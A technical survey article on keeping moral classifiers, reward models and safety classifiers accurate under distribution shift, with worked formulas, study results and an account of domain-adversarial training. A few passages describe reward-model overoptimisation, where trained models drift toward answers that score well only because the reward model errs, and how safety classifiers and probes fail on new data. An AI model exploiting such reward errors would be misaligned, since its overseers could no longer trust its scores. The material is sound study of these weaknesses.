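# Keeping learned judgements of acceptable behaviour stable under distribution shift

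## Models that judge conduct, and how their data change

A judgement model is a machine-learning model trained on human verdicts to score or classify conduct. The conduct may be a social-media post, a chatbot's answer, or a step that a software agent is about to take. The verdict may be a label ("hateful", "not hateful") or a preference between two answers. People use these models when there are far too many cases to read themselves. The training data come from particular websites, years and annotators. Distribution shift is a statistical difference between the cases a model was trained on and the cases it is used to judge. It is a common reason why a model's verdicts match people's in testing but stop matching them later.

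### What the models look like

Some judgement models classify the moral content of a text. In *Less Is Moral*, Fu and Rizoiu (2026) describe CHARM, which estimates which of five "moral foundations" from social psychology a text appeals to: care, fairness, loyalty, authority or purity. They built it on LLaMA-3.1-8B, an open language model with eight billion parameters, and trained it mainly on tweets, Reddit comments and news articles that already had moral labels. In *Learning Norms from Stories*, Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier to judge simply whether a behaviour is socially acceptable. Labelling took almost no extra work because the examples came from *Goofus & Gallant*, an American children's comic strip in which Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does.

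A reward model scores the answers of another model, and those scores then steer that other model's training. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, describe this as separating what a system should achieve, which the reward model learns from human feedback, from how to achieve it, which the system learns by chasing the score. For language models the feedback usually consists of comparisons. An annotator sees a prompt $s$ and two answers, and picks one. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, assumes that each answer has a hidden score $R$ and that the chance of preferring $a_1$ to $a_0$ depends on the difference between their scores:

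$$P(a_1 \succ a_0 \mid s) = \sigma\big(R(s,a_1) - R(s,a_0)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training looks for parameters $\theta$ that make the annotators' actual choices probable. With $a_w$ for the answer that won and $a_l$ for the one that lost, the loss to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(R_\theta(s,a_w) - R_\theta(s,a_l)\big)\big]$$

The loss is low when the model scores the winner above the loser, and high when it does the reverse. It is 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) when the scores are equal, 0.13 when the winner is two points ahead, and 2.13 when the winner is two points behind. Once the winner is well ahead, widening the gap barely lowers the loss, so training mostly changes how the model scores pairs that it has in the wrong order or cannot separate. The amount of data can be modest. According to the textbook *Reinforcement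 Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the reward model for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI system of this type, learned from comparisons on 33,000 prompts.

Safety classifiers flag content or actions that could do harm. CHARM contains a small one, which estimates the probability that a text is hate speech as $\sigma(w^\top u)$. Here $u$ is a representation, the vector of internal features that a model computes from an input and uses to reach its verdict, and $w$ is a list of learned weights, one for each feature. An activation probe can have the same form, but its $u$ comes from inside a language model that is performing another task, such as answering a user. The probe needs little extra computation because the language model has already computed $u$, but it is specific to that language model.

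### Covariate, label and concept shift

Kouw and Loog (2019), in *A review of domain adaptation without target labels*, define a domain as a probability distribution $p(x,y)$ over inputs $x$ and labels $y$. For judgement models, $x$ is the text or action and $y$ is the verdict. The labelled training data come from the source domain, $p_S$. The model has to work in the target domain, $p_T$, which usually has plenty of inputs but no verdicts. A platform, a language, a topic or a community can each be a domain.

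The joint distribution factors as $p(y \mid x)\,p(x)$ or as $p(x \mid y)\,p(y)$, and the standard kinds of shift differ in which factor changes.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, $p_S(x) \neq p_T(x)$, but the right verdict for any given input does not, $p_S(y \mid x) = p_T(y \mid x)$. Suppose a model learned to spot bullying in tweets about politics and now has to spot it on a forum for amateur football clubs. The forum has fewer sentences about senators and more about goalkeepers, but "Nobody wants you here, go home" is bullying in both places.

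It may seem odd that this does any damage, given that the rule has not changed. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain it for reward models. Generally no setting of the parameters reproduces human preferences exactly, so training settles for the closest approximation, and "closest" means closest on the source data. Write $\theta^\circ$ for the parameters with the lowest expected loss on the source and $\theta^*$ for those with the lowest expected loss on the target. Then $\mathcal{L}_T(\theta^\circ) \geq \mathcal{L}_T(\theta^*)$, and collecting more source data does not close the gap. (With limited data there is also plain ignorance: the model has seen too few goalkeepers.)

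Under label shift, the shares of acceptable and unacceptable cases change but each class looks the same as before, so $p_S(y) \neq p_T(y)$ but $p_S(x \mid y) = p_T(x \mid y)$. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) uses medical diagnosis as its main example, because diseases cause symptoms and an epidemic increases the number of patients without changing what the disease looks like. Fraud is a similar case in conduct. The sender's purpose produces the wording, so fraudulent messages may make up half of a marketplace's reported messages but only one in twenty of all messages sent, while being worded the same way in both.

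By Bayes' rule, label shift multiplies the odds that any message is fraudulent by the same factor, the new base-rate odds divided by the old. In that example, the base rate falls from 50% to 5%, so the factor is 1/19. A message with a 90% probability of fraud in the source (odds of 9 to 1) has a 32% probability in the target (odds of 9 to 19). The order of the messages, from most to least suspicious, stays the same.

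Concept shift is a change in the right verdict for the same input, so $p_S(y \mid x) \neq p_T(y \mid x)$. In the pure case, $p(x)$ is unchanged. For example, many readers in 1940 saw "The teacher caned the boy for talking back" as a description of ordinary discipline, while most readers now see it as a description of an assault.

These definitions come from *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012), which adds a condition about causes. It reserves covariate shift for problems where the input determines the label, and label shift (which it calls "prior probability shift") for problems where the label produces the input. Most verdicts on conduct belong to the first group, since people read the text and then decide. Fraud fits the second group better. Others use the terms more loosely. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance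 of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives much the same formulas but illustrates label shift with the arrival of a new class.

Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside the case in which the inputs and the verdicts on them both change, partly because they thought it was rarer and impossible to solve. It is hard to accept that this case is rarer for conduct, because a new community usually brings its own vocabulary and its own rules at the same time.

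Unlabelled data from the target cannot show which kind of shift has occurred. Suppose a slur turns up twice as often on a platform this month. Abuse may have increased, people may be quoting a news story, or the group the slur insults may have started using it about themselves. Each explanation fits the same unlabelled posts but calls for a different correction. Tasche (2023) makes the general point that inputs alone cannot distinguish joint distributions that agree on the inputs, so the analyst has to bring in an outside assumption, often a causal one. Kouw and Loog draw the practical consequence that every adaptive classifier fails on some problem.

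### Where shift comes from

New topics and platforms mostly change the inputs. Kouw and Loog note that "oncogenic" and "mutated" are far more common in biomedical articles than in financial news, and that product reviews differ between product categories. Inputs also vary in length and genre. In Fu and Rizoiu's test sets, everyday rules of thumb average 14 tokens (words or pieces of words) and debate arguments about 70, so the evidence for a verdict may be in one phrase or spread across a paragraph. A single dataset can also contain several domains. *A Data Fusion Framework for Multi-Domain Morality Learning* (2023) suggests splitting large moral datasets by topic, or even treating each annotator as a domain.

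Moving to a new language changes nearly every surface feature of the text at once. If the speakers of that language also have different norms, the judgements of what is acceptable change too.

Norms also change within one community. The comic strip *Goofus & Gallant* has appeared since 1940, and Al Nahian and colleagues used only strips from 1995 to 2017 because its conventions had changed so much. One of their test sets came from *Plotto*, a 1928 handbook of story plots, and they had to remove its openly racist and misogynistic entries.

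Verdicts on the same texts can change when the annotators or their instructions change. In the *Goofus & Gallant* experiment, this effect is hard to separate from other changes in the data. The best classifier reached an accuracy of .908 on unseen sentences from the comic, .741 on *Plotto* and .650 on summaries of science-fiction plots. Both the stories and the labelling methods differed between these sets. In the comic, the label records which character acted. For the other two sets, five crowd workers judged each sentence, and their instructions were to consider whether the behaviour would be surprising in context, which is not quite the same as whether it is wrong. When twenty people labelled the comic under that crowd procedure, they matched its official labels only .818 of the time, less often than the classifier did. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from a change in what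 the labels measure rather than a failure to understand new stories, but the published figures don't show how much.

Using a reward model to train a language model creates a distribution shift. The reward model learns from comparisons of answers by an early version of the language model. Training then changes the language model to raise its score, and its answers drift away from anything the annotators saw. Ackermann and colleagues describe how the score typically keeps rising while quality, as people judge it, levels off or falls. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) treats the older answers as the source and the current ones as the target, which makes this a domain adaptation problem. The shift is worse than an ordinary change of platform in one respect, because forum users do not choose their words to score well with a classifier, whereas training favours high-scoring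 answers, including those that score well because the reward model is wrong about them. Developers commonly add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, which limits both the drift and what training can achieve.

Activation probes can face distribution shift even when the text they judge hasn't changed. Their input is a vector of activations, so an update to the underlying language model may give the same sentence a different vector. The update may also change what a given direction in activation space represents, so that the probe's weights no longer measure what they were trained to measure. An update that does both causes covariate shift and concept shift together.

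### What "stable" should mean

A stable judgement model gives the same verdict wherever the same norm applies. Its verdict should change when the norm does, as between a violent video game and a school playground. Giving the same verdict in every domain is therefore the wrong target. A model that approves of everything would meet it, as would one that applies the manners of 1940 to the present, and neither is useful.

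A change in $p(x)$ alone should not alter the verdict on a given case, but a change in $p(y \mid x)$ should if it reflects a real difference in norms. Under label shift, the verdict should stay the same when the text is clear enough to settle the case. When a message is ambiguous, the base rate is legitimate evidence and may change the verdict, as in the fraud example.

This definition assumes that each case has a right verdict, but people often don't agree on one. Al Nahian and colleagues discarded *Plotto* entries if more than one of the five crowd workers disagreed with the majority, and science-fiction sentences if any of them did. This reduced the entries from 900 to 555 and the sentences from 800 to 445. Accuracy on the remaining items measures performance on clear cases, and a model could be perfectly stable on those but erratic on the rest.

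### Ranking cases and deciding them

Most judgement models produce a score, and someone then picks a threshold above which a case counts as unacceptable. The ranking of cases by score can stay accurate when the decisions made at the threshold don't, and vice versa, so the two need separate measures.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (often just AUC), is the probability that a randomly chosen unacceptable case scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. It measures how well a model ranks cases, with .5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect order. The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable cases that the model flags at a given threshold. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged cases that are unacceptable) and recall (the share of unacceptable cases that the model flags), so it is high only if both are high.

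Here is the fraud example again, with 1,000 messages in each domain and a classifier whose threshold and behaviour on each class do not change:

| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent messages | 500 | 50 |
| of these, flagged | 450 | 45 |
| Honest messages | 500 | 950 |
| of these, flagged | 20 | 38 |
| Recall | .90 | .90 |
| False-positive rate | .04 | .04 |
| Precision | .96 | .54 |
| F1 | .93 | .68 |

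AUROC is the same in both columns because the scores within each class have the same distribution. But F1 drops by a quarter, and nearly half of the accusations are now false.

Fu and Rizoiu's results have this pattern. CHARM's AUC is .87 both on tweets of a kind it trained on and on debate arguments it had never seen, while its F1 falls from .72 to .54. AUC alone would suggest that the model transfers perfectly, and F1 alone would suggest that it fails. Most likely, the model still ranks cases about as well, but a threshold suited to tweets no longer suits the new mix of cases. These results don't support a stronger conclusion because, as the table shows, rarer positives can cause such a fall in F1 on their own.

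*Fairness Metric Design Exploration in Multi-Domain Moral Sentiment Classification using Transformer-Based Models* (2025) gives a more extreme example, in which moral classifiers were moved between Twitter and Reddit. For the authority label, models trained on Twitter lost only a little precision on Reddit, but recall fell almost to .01 or .02 because they had practically stopped using the label. Recall alone cannot show whether the models could no longer recognise such posts or still ranked them highest but scored them just below the threshold. The first problem requires retraining, while the second can be fixed by lowering the threshold.

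Which measure matters depends on the use. A safety classifier that blocks messages makes decisions. For detectors in safety-critical systems, Hodge and colleagues recommend a testable requirement: a stated false-positive rate at a stated true-positive rate (another name for recall). A reward model that picks the best of several answers to one prompt only has to put them in the right order. Order is not enough when a developer reuses the model to reject every answer below some score. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score leaves it unchanged, and *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that even with ample comparisons the learned reward approaches the true one only up to an additive constant. A score of zero from such a model therefore has no fixed meaning, even in the source domain,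 until someone checks it against verdicts on single answers.

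## How judgement models fail on new data

A judgement model learns whatever separates acceptable from unacceptable cases in its training data. The norm that the annotators applied separates them, but the topic of a conversation, a few swear words, or how ordinary an answer sounds may also do so. A feature is spurious if it predicts the verdict in the training data but is not a reason for it. A model that relies on a spurious feature can do well on every test from the source domain, because the feature predicts the verdict there too.

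### Sounding right instead of following the instruction

In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) built 69 pairs of source and target datasets to find out what reward models learn from examples of good and bad answers. Each example is an instruction with two answers, and the reward model has to pick the one that follows the instruction better, so guessing scores 50%. They fine-tuned LLaMA-30B, Meta's 2023 language model, on several hundred source examples and tested it on the target. They also fine-tuned it on target examples to check that it could do the task.

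Many of the shifts were simply large, and the models performed well on them. A reward model trained on Python programming picked the better answer to US history questions 84% of the time. A model trained on easy visual puzzles was about 75% accurate on much harder ones.

Other shifts probed for particular mistakes, and some of those results were far worse than guessing:

| Source | Target | Accuracy | Accuracy of choosing the more predictable answer | Accuracy after training on the target |
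|---|---|---|---|---|
| US history | Instructions that ask for an unhelpful answer | 12% | 14% | 100% |
| Visual puzzles | Trick questions with a tempting wrong answer | 13% | 37% | 100% |
| Python | Instructions that ask for a wrong answer | 42% | 18% | 95% |
| Maths | Instructions that offer a reward for disobeying them | 46% | 48% | 92% |
| Python | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 59% | 41% | 94% |

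A model that had learned nothing useful would score about 50%, so a score of 12% means this model had learned a quite reliable pattern that led to wrong answers on this target.

The fourth column suggests what that might be. It shows results for the language model before any fine-tuning, using the rule "choose the answer with the lower perplexity". Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text, so it is low for text that resembles the model's original training data. Across all the shifts, the fine-tuned reward models agreed with this crude rule on 70% of target examples, but chose the correct answer, the one that followed the instruction, on only 66%.

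Clymer and colleagues found little evidence that low perplexity was the spurious feature the models learned from the source data, even though preferring low-perplexity text gave the right answer there 67% to 78% of the time. If the models had learned this rule from the source data, those trained on sources where it worked better should have followed it more closely, but the correlation was only 0.2. Clymer and colleagues suggest instead that fine-tuning brings out features common in internet text, such as the manner of a helpful and agreeable writer, and that low perplexity merely accompanies those features. They consider the evidence for this weak too. So nobody has established exactly what these models tracked, although it plainly wasn't instruction-following.

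Larger models did better on the shifts that were merely large, but they did not improve on average on the probing shifts. Their mistakes on the probing shifts also overlapped more with those of the perplexity rule.

Accuracy on the training dataset was also a poor predictor of which training method would transfer best. On the 15 hardest shifts, Clymer and colleagues compared LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights, with mass mean shift, which scores an answer by where its internal activations lie between the averages for good and bad answers. When training and test examples came from the same dataset, LoRA averaged 94% and mass mean shift 86%. On the shifted data, mass mean shift did better, scoring 12 to LoRA's 4 on a scale where the perplexity rule scores 0 and the model's full capability about 48. Even so, mass mean shift was close to guessing, or worse,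 on six of the 15 shifts.

These figures show possible failures but not how common they are, because the researchers wrote the probing sets to expose failures and used ChatGPT to generate much of the text. A little target data often helped greatly. For most of the shifts they examined, the result changed completely when six of the 650 training examples came from the target data, though a learned preference for short answers persisted even with many more.

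### Abuse detectors on another platform

Abuse detection shows the same weakness on real posts. In *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020) trained a version of BERT, a small language model from 2018, on about 160,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Crowd workers had marked roughly a tenth of the comments as toxic. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko then tested the classifier on tweets from two other research datasets, whose annotators had sorted offensive tweets into abusive, hateful, sexist and racist.

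On the new data, the classifier recognised 94% of the abusive tweets, but 62% of the hateful ones, 35% of the racist ones and only 26% of the sexist ones. Its macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the offensive and the harmless class) was still high, at about .90, because abusive tweets make up nearly three quarters of the offensive test cases.

Much of what the classifier had learned was to detect swearing. Among tweets full of explicit profanity, it caught at least 99% of the offensive ones in every category, but it labelled only 26% of the few dozen harmless ones in the test set as harmless.

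Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko sorted the Wikipedia comments into 20 topics using a topic model, a statistical method that groups words which tend to occur together. Eleven of the topics were about running an encyclopedia, with top words such as "page", "edit", "delete" and "copyright". These topics accounted for 54% of all comments and 58% of the harmless ones. A classifier can learn from them that talk about editing is harmless, which is true but doesn't help it judge tweets. When the researchers trained a classifier on these topics alone, it labelled many ordinary tweets as toxic, apparently because they didn't resemble discussions about editing.

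They then trained again on two reduced versions of the data, one without the harmless comments in the editing topics and one without any comments in those topics.

| Test set | All training data | Without harmless editing comments | Without any editing comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive tweets, accuracy | .94 | .96 | .95 |
| Hateful tweets, accuracy | .62 | .67 | .65 |
| Sexist tweets, accuracy | .26 | .30 | .28 |
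| Racist tweets, accuracy | .35 | .40 | .32 |
| Harmless tweets, accuracy | .96 | .97 | .97 |
| All tweets, macro-F1 | .89 | .91 | .90 |
| Wikipedia comments, macro-F1 | .89 | .89 | .89 |

Dropping harmless comments also raises the share of toxic ones from about one in ten to one in five. That alone would make a classifier more likely to flag comments, and in separate runs Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko confirmed that changing the ratio improves accuracy on offensive tweets but reduces it on harmless ones. Dropping the harmless comments improved accuracy on both, so the ratio can't be the whole explanation. The amount of data can't be either, since tripling a balanced training set from 10,000 to 30,000 comments made no difference to average accuracy.

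The last row is perhaps the most useful. The Wikipedia test set still contained editing comments, yet the score on it did not fall, so more than half of the labels had added nothing measurable even for Wikipedia data. Since the topic model needs no labels, a developer could remove such material before paying anyone to annotate it.

The gains are small, though. The best version still missed 70% of the sexist tweets, and dropping the toxic editing comments as well made it worse on racist ones. Deletion removes distracting comments but can't add the examples of sexism that the source data lacks. Part of the gap also comes from different definitions. The Wikipedia annotators looked for comments likely to drive someone out of a discussion, and a calmly worded tweet that belittles women may not qualify.

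Detectors trained only on Wikipedia comments still do worse on new data. *HateBench* (2025) reports that the scores of one such detector, Detoxify (Original), drop markedly on datasets it was not trained on. Detectors trained on several datasets generally hold up better, according to the same paper.

A detector can also classify a message correctly for a bad reason. Requiring it to mark the offending words makes it less likely to be right by luck. Schouten, Barbarestani and colleagues (2023) did this in *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection*, using SemEval, a dataset of comments on news sites, and HateXplain, a dataset of posts from Twitter and Gab. They compared a BERT model fine-tuned on marked words, a word list built from the same training data, and published lists of abusive words compiled independently of both datasets. The table gives F1 scores, out of 100, for marking the right characters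 in messages already known to be toxic. The published list in the table is the larger of two by Wiegand and colleagues.

| Method | Tested on HateXplain, trained on HateXplain | Tested on HateXplain, trained on SemEval | Tested on SemEval, trained on SemEval | Tested on SemEval, trained on HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BERT | 74.9 | 42.7 | 64.4 | 25.7 |
| Word list from training data | 64.7 | 24.6 | 59.8 | 13.6 |
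| Published word list (no training) | 44.9 | 44.9 | 46.1 | 46.1 |

On average, the fine-tuned language models kept about half of their in-domain score, and the home-made word lists kept about a third. A third approach, which trains a classifier on whole messages and then calculates which words influenced it most, kept 62%, but its in-domain score was lower to begin with. The published lists scored highest in both cross-domain directions, even though they ignore context and mark the "ho" and "lame" in "somehow blame".

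The fine-tuned models missed plainly toxic words and sometimes marked the target of the abuse as abusive, as with "republican" in "republican you are not welcome here". The name of an often-insulted group is a good example of a spurious feature.

Schouten and colleagues point out that they used only BERT and two datasets, and they doubted the labels in 41% of the HateXplain errors they examined and 24% of the SemEval ones. SemEval annotators had also extracted toxic wording, while HateXplain annotators had highlighted whatever justified their verdict on the post. Some of the drop in score may reflect that difference.

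### Asking annotators for facts or for verdicts

A change in the question put to annotators can matter on its own. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested the shortcut of asking people for the facts and then having a computer apply the rule. The University of Toronto illustrates the study with dogs in an apartment building. One group says whether a dog is large, badly groomed or aggressive, while another says whether it breaks the building's rule against such dogs. In principle, the answers should match.

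The researchers wrote four such rules, covering clothes at an office or school, school meals, dogs in apartments, and comments in an online forum. Each rule named three forbidden features. The researchers collected 2,000 photographs or text snippets for each rule, and 20 people judged every item under each condition. In the descriptive condition, people saw the features but not the rule, and a "yes" to any feature counted as a violation. In the normative condition, people saw the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then picked the features that justified their answer.

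People found more violations when they thought they were only describing than when they were judging. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothes and comments, and between 15 and 20 for meals and dogs. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant for 38% of individual meals, and for 63% of those whose features people disagreed about. People also reported 11 of the 12 features less often when judging violations than when describing.

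Missing context does not fully explain the gap. "High skin exposure" might mean one thing at a party and another at the office, but a gap remained when the researchers told the descriptive group what setting to bear in mind. Asking about compliance instead of violation made no significant difference, nor did asking for the features before the verdict. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when their answer amounts to an accusation, because a wrong accusation, unlike a wrong description, may harm someone.

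This is concept shift, but of an unusual kind, because the norm hasn't changed, only the question.

The difference between descriptive and normative labels carries over to models trained on them. Balagopalan and colleagues trained image and text classifiers on each kind of label and tested them against normative labels. In all four settings, the models trained on descriptive labels were less accurate and predicted too many violations. The average loss in accuracy was about as large as that from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding at least half of the data. For forum comments, switching to normative labels raised accuracy by 5.5%, while moving to a larger language model raised it by 2.1%.

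The rules were invented and the judges were all workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, so the size of the gap may not carry over to real moderators. The gap was also smallest for text, where some comparisons between models were not statistically significant. Still, its direction was the same in every setting. A developer who buys ready-made "toxicity" labels to enforce a code of conduct is making this substitution.

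### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

The experiments so far have mostly used older models. Newer models are pretrained on far more text, but this does not appear to close the gap. The size of the remaining gap is hard to estimate.

*The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) tested reward models that judge answers about images. Models were trained on each of three datasets and tested on all three. Average accuracy was 91.4% when the training and test data came from the same dataset and 68.1% when they came from different ones. Training on one of the datasets, POVID, gave 100% accuracy on POVID but as little as 47.8% on another dataset, which is no better than chance. The paper attributes much of this drop to cues in a single modality. For example, if the wording of the answers shows which one annotators preferred, a model can learn to choose it without using the image.

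*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 100 reward models on 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users. Models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench, but the format had changed along with the prompts. In the original, a model chooses between two answers, while in the new version it must pick the only good answer out of four. If a model ranks a good answer above a bad one 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it will rank a good answer above three bad ones with probability $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$, a fall of 17 points without any distribution shift. Real errors are probably correlated, which would make this fall smaller, but the format could still explain a good part of the 20-point drop.

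Differences between subjects within *RewardBench 2* are more informative because nearly all of them use the same format. The top model in the published ranking scored 98.4% at spotting off-topic answers, 96.7% on safety and 66.3% on precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". Another model scored 95.8% on safety and 37.2% on precise instructions, where guessing gives 25%. Some tasks are harder than others, so these gaps don't measure shift alone either, but they show that a good safety score is weak evidence that a model judges other subjects well. Malik and colleagues also found that a high-scoring reward model can work poorly in training if it descends from a different family of language models than the model being trained.

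The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reports similar, smaller results. In one experiment, replacing some words in the answers with random ones cut a reward model's accuracy from 72.3% to 65.7%. In another, a model trained to score steps in mathematical solutions generalised to physics and chemistry but did much worse in psychology and history.

For safety classifiers, the policy may change along with the data. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) reports that QwenGuard, which judges images, scores 84.6 on its own benchmark and 43.6 on other safety tests. The same paper deliberately varies the policy and finds that training on a very extreme one worsens performance under the others. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that classifiers with strong results on well-known datasets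 fail on a more detailed list of harms, including attempts to lure users off a platform and deceptive ways of making money. Both papers introduce competing models, which is a reason to wait for independent replications.

In the broadest recent test, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026, *When Does Hate Transfer?*) fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B to detect hate speech in each of 14 languages and tested every version on all 14. Macro-F1 ranged from 75 to 96 when the training and test languages were the same, but depended heavily on the pair when they differed. Training on Urdu gave 85 on Hindi, as good as training on Hindi itself, and training on English gave 78 on French. But training on Bengali gave only 42 on German, and training on Chinese gave 38 on Arabic. Half the posts in the German and Arabic test sets are hateful, so a model that put every post in the same class would score 33. The low scores suggest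 that the models may have put nearly every post in one class, in which case moving the classification threshold might recover some of the loss.

Pooling the data did not reliably help. One model trained on all 14 languages gained 5 points on Spanish but lost 16 on Persian and 16 on Malay. Training on groups of languages that transferred well to one another did at least as well as single-language training in every language, and up to 6 points better in some. Bokaei and colleagues acknowledge that they picked the groups from the same table of scores, so this is weaker evidence than a fresh test would be. Each language also had its own dataset and annotators, whose effects can't be separated from the effect of language.

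### What the failures have in common

In all these cases, the usual test on held-out source data gave little or no warning, because the held-out data had the same flaw as the training data.

If a model relies entirely on a spurious feature, its accuracy in any domain equals the rate at which that feature agrees with the right verdict there. The rate is high in the source domain, or the model would not have learned the feature, but it can take any value in the target domain. The perplexity rule was right on only 14% of the instructions that asked for an unhelpful answer, and the reward model from US history scored 12%. Only cases where the feature and the norm disagree, such as friendly swearing or a polite insult, can expose the problem. Ordinary source data contain few such cases, and collecting more data of the same kind mostly adds cases where the two agree.

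When annotators answered a different question or applied a different policy from the one used in deployment, the model may have learned exactly what they taught it and still be wrong. The held-out verdicts agree with the model because they were collected in the same way as the training verdicts. The error appears only when someone collects verdicts under the rule that will apply in deployment.

A model that relies on a spurious feature needs different treatment from one that hasn't learned the new domain's norm. Making a model ignore the feature can help when the norm is the same in both domains, but it can't teach the model a norm that was absent from the source labels. A move to a new platform often involves both faults, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show how much of the drop each one causes.

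## Domain-adversarial training and its use on moral text

Domain-adversarial training adapts a classifier to a domain that has no labelled data. It trains the classifier on labelled source texts while changing the representation so that a second classifier can't tell source texts from target texts. Features that mostly indicate where a comment comes from, such as vocabulary about editing Wikipedia, should disappear from the representation, so the first classifier has to base its verdict on features that both domains share.

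*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) sets out the general method. Two research groups applied it to moral text in 2023 and 2024. Both reported gains, but it is doubtful how much the adversarial part contributed.

### Two heads and a reversed gradient

The network has an encoder that turns an input $x$ into a representation $u$, a task head that predicts the verdict from $u$, and a domain head that predicts from $u$ whether the input came from the source or the target. During training, source examples pass through both heads, while target examples pass only through the domain head because they have no verdicts for the task head to learn from. After training, the developer can discard the domain head.

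Write $\theta_f$, $\theta_y$ and $\theta_d$ for the parameters of the encoder, task head and domain head, $\mathcal{L}_y$ for the loss on verdicts and $\mathcal{L}_d$ for the loss on domains. Each training step makes three updates, where $\mu$ is the step size and $\lambda$ is the weight of the adversarial part:

$$\theta_y \leftarrow \theta_y - \mu\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_y}{\partial \theta_y}, \qquad \theta_d \leftarrow \theta_d - \mu\lambda\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_d}{\partial \theta_d}, \qquad \theta_f \leftarrow \theta_f - \mu\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_y}{\partial \theta_f} - \lambda\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_d}{\partial \theta_f}\right)$$

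The update to $\theta_y$ makes the task head better at predicting verdicts, and the update to $\theta_d$ makes the domain head better at telling the domains apart. The update to $\theta_f$ changes the encoder so that verdicts become easier to predict and domains become harder to predict. The minus sign inside the brackets is the only difference from ordinary two-task training. With a plus sign, the encoder would learn to make the domains easier to tell apart.

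Standard software computes these gradients backwards from the loss, layer by layer, and is set up to minimise the same loss in every layer. To make their method work in this software, Ganin and colleagues put a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the domain head. This layer passes $u$ forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −1 on the way back, so the domain head receives the ordinary gradient and the encoder receives the opposite one. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014), an earlier paper by Ganin and Lempitsky, the layer multiplies by $-\lambda$ instead, which applies the weight to the gradient that reaches the encoder.

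Suppose the representation is a single number $u$, and the domain head gives the probability that a text comes from the target as $\sigma(u)$. For a target text with $u = 2$, that probability is .88, and the gradient of the domain loss with respect to $u$ is .88 − 1 = −.12. Ordinary training would raise $u$ and make the text easier to recognise as a target text. The reversed gradient is +.12, so training lowers $u$ towards 0, where the domain head gives each domain a probability of .50. Similarly, a source text at $u = -2$ moves up towards 0.

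If $u$ also helps to predict the verdict, the task loss opposes its removal, and the size of $\lambda$ largely determines whether it is kept. The method cannot distinguish a spurious feature that differs between domains from one that is a real reason for the verdict.

Ganin and colleagues first show the method on an artificial problem. The source is two interlocking crescents of 150 points each, one per class, and the target is a similar set rotated by 35 degrees, without labels. An ordinary network with 15 hidden units classified the source points accurately but misclassified some of the target points. With adversarial training, the same network classified both sets perfectly. Ganin and colleagues also report improvements on real data, including sentiment in Amazon reviews of different kinds of product. The crescents are a favourable case, because both classes are equally common in the source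 and the target.

### The bound on target error

The idea of making domains indistinguishable comes from a theorem in Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), *A theory of learning from different domains*. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of classifiers that a method can choose from, and let $\epsilon_S(h)$ and $\epsilon_T(h)$ be the error rates of a classifier $h$ in the source and the target. Leaving out a term for sampling error, the theorem is:

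$$\epsilon_T(h) \;\leq\; \epsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(S,T) + \beta, \qquad \beta = \min_{h' \in \mathcal{H}}\big[\epsilon_S(h') + \epsilon_T(h')\big]$$

The distance $d$ depends on how often two classifiers disagree:

$$d(S,T) = 2\sup_{h,h' \in \mathcal{H}} \Big|\Pr_S[h(x) \neq h'(x)] - \Pr_T[h(x) \neq h'(x)]\Big|$$

Half of $d$ is therefore the largest difference between source and target in how often any two classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$ disagree. The last term, $\beta$, is the lowest joint error (source error plus target error) that any single classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ can achieve.

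The proof compares $h$ with that classifier, written $h^*$. In the target, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree, so $\epsilon_T(h)$ is at most $\epsilon_T(h^*)$ plus their rate of disagreement in the target. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement in the source by at most $\frac{1}{2}d$. In the source, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which happens at a rate of at most $\epsilon_S(h) + \epsilon_S(h^*)$. Combining these bounds gives the theorem. With a source error of .05, a $\frac{1}{2}d$ of .10 and a $\beta$ of .06, the target error is at most .21.

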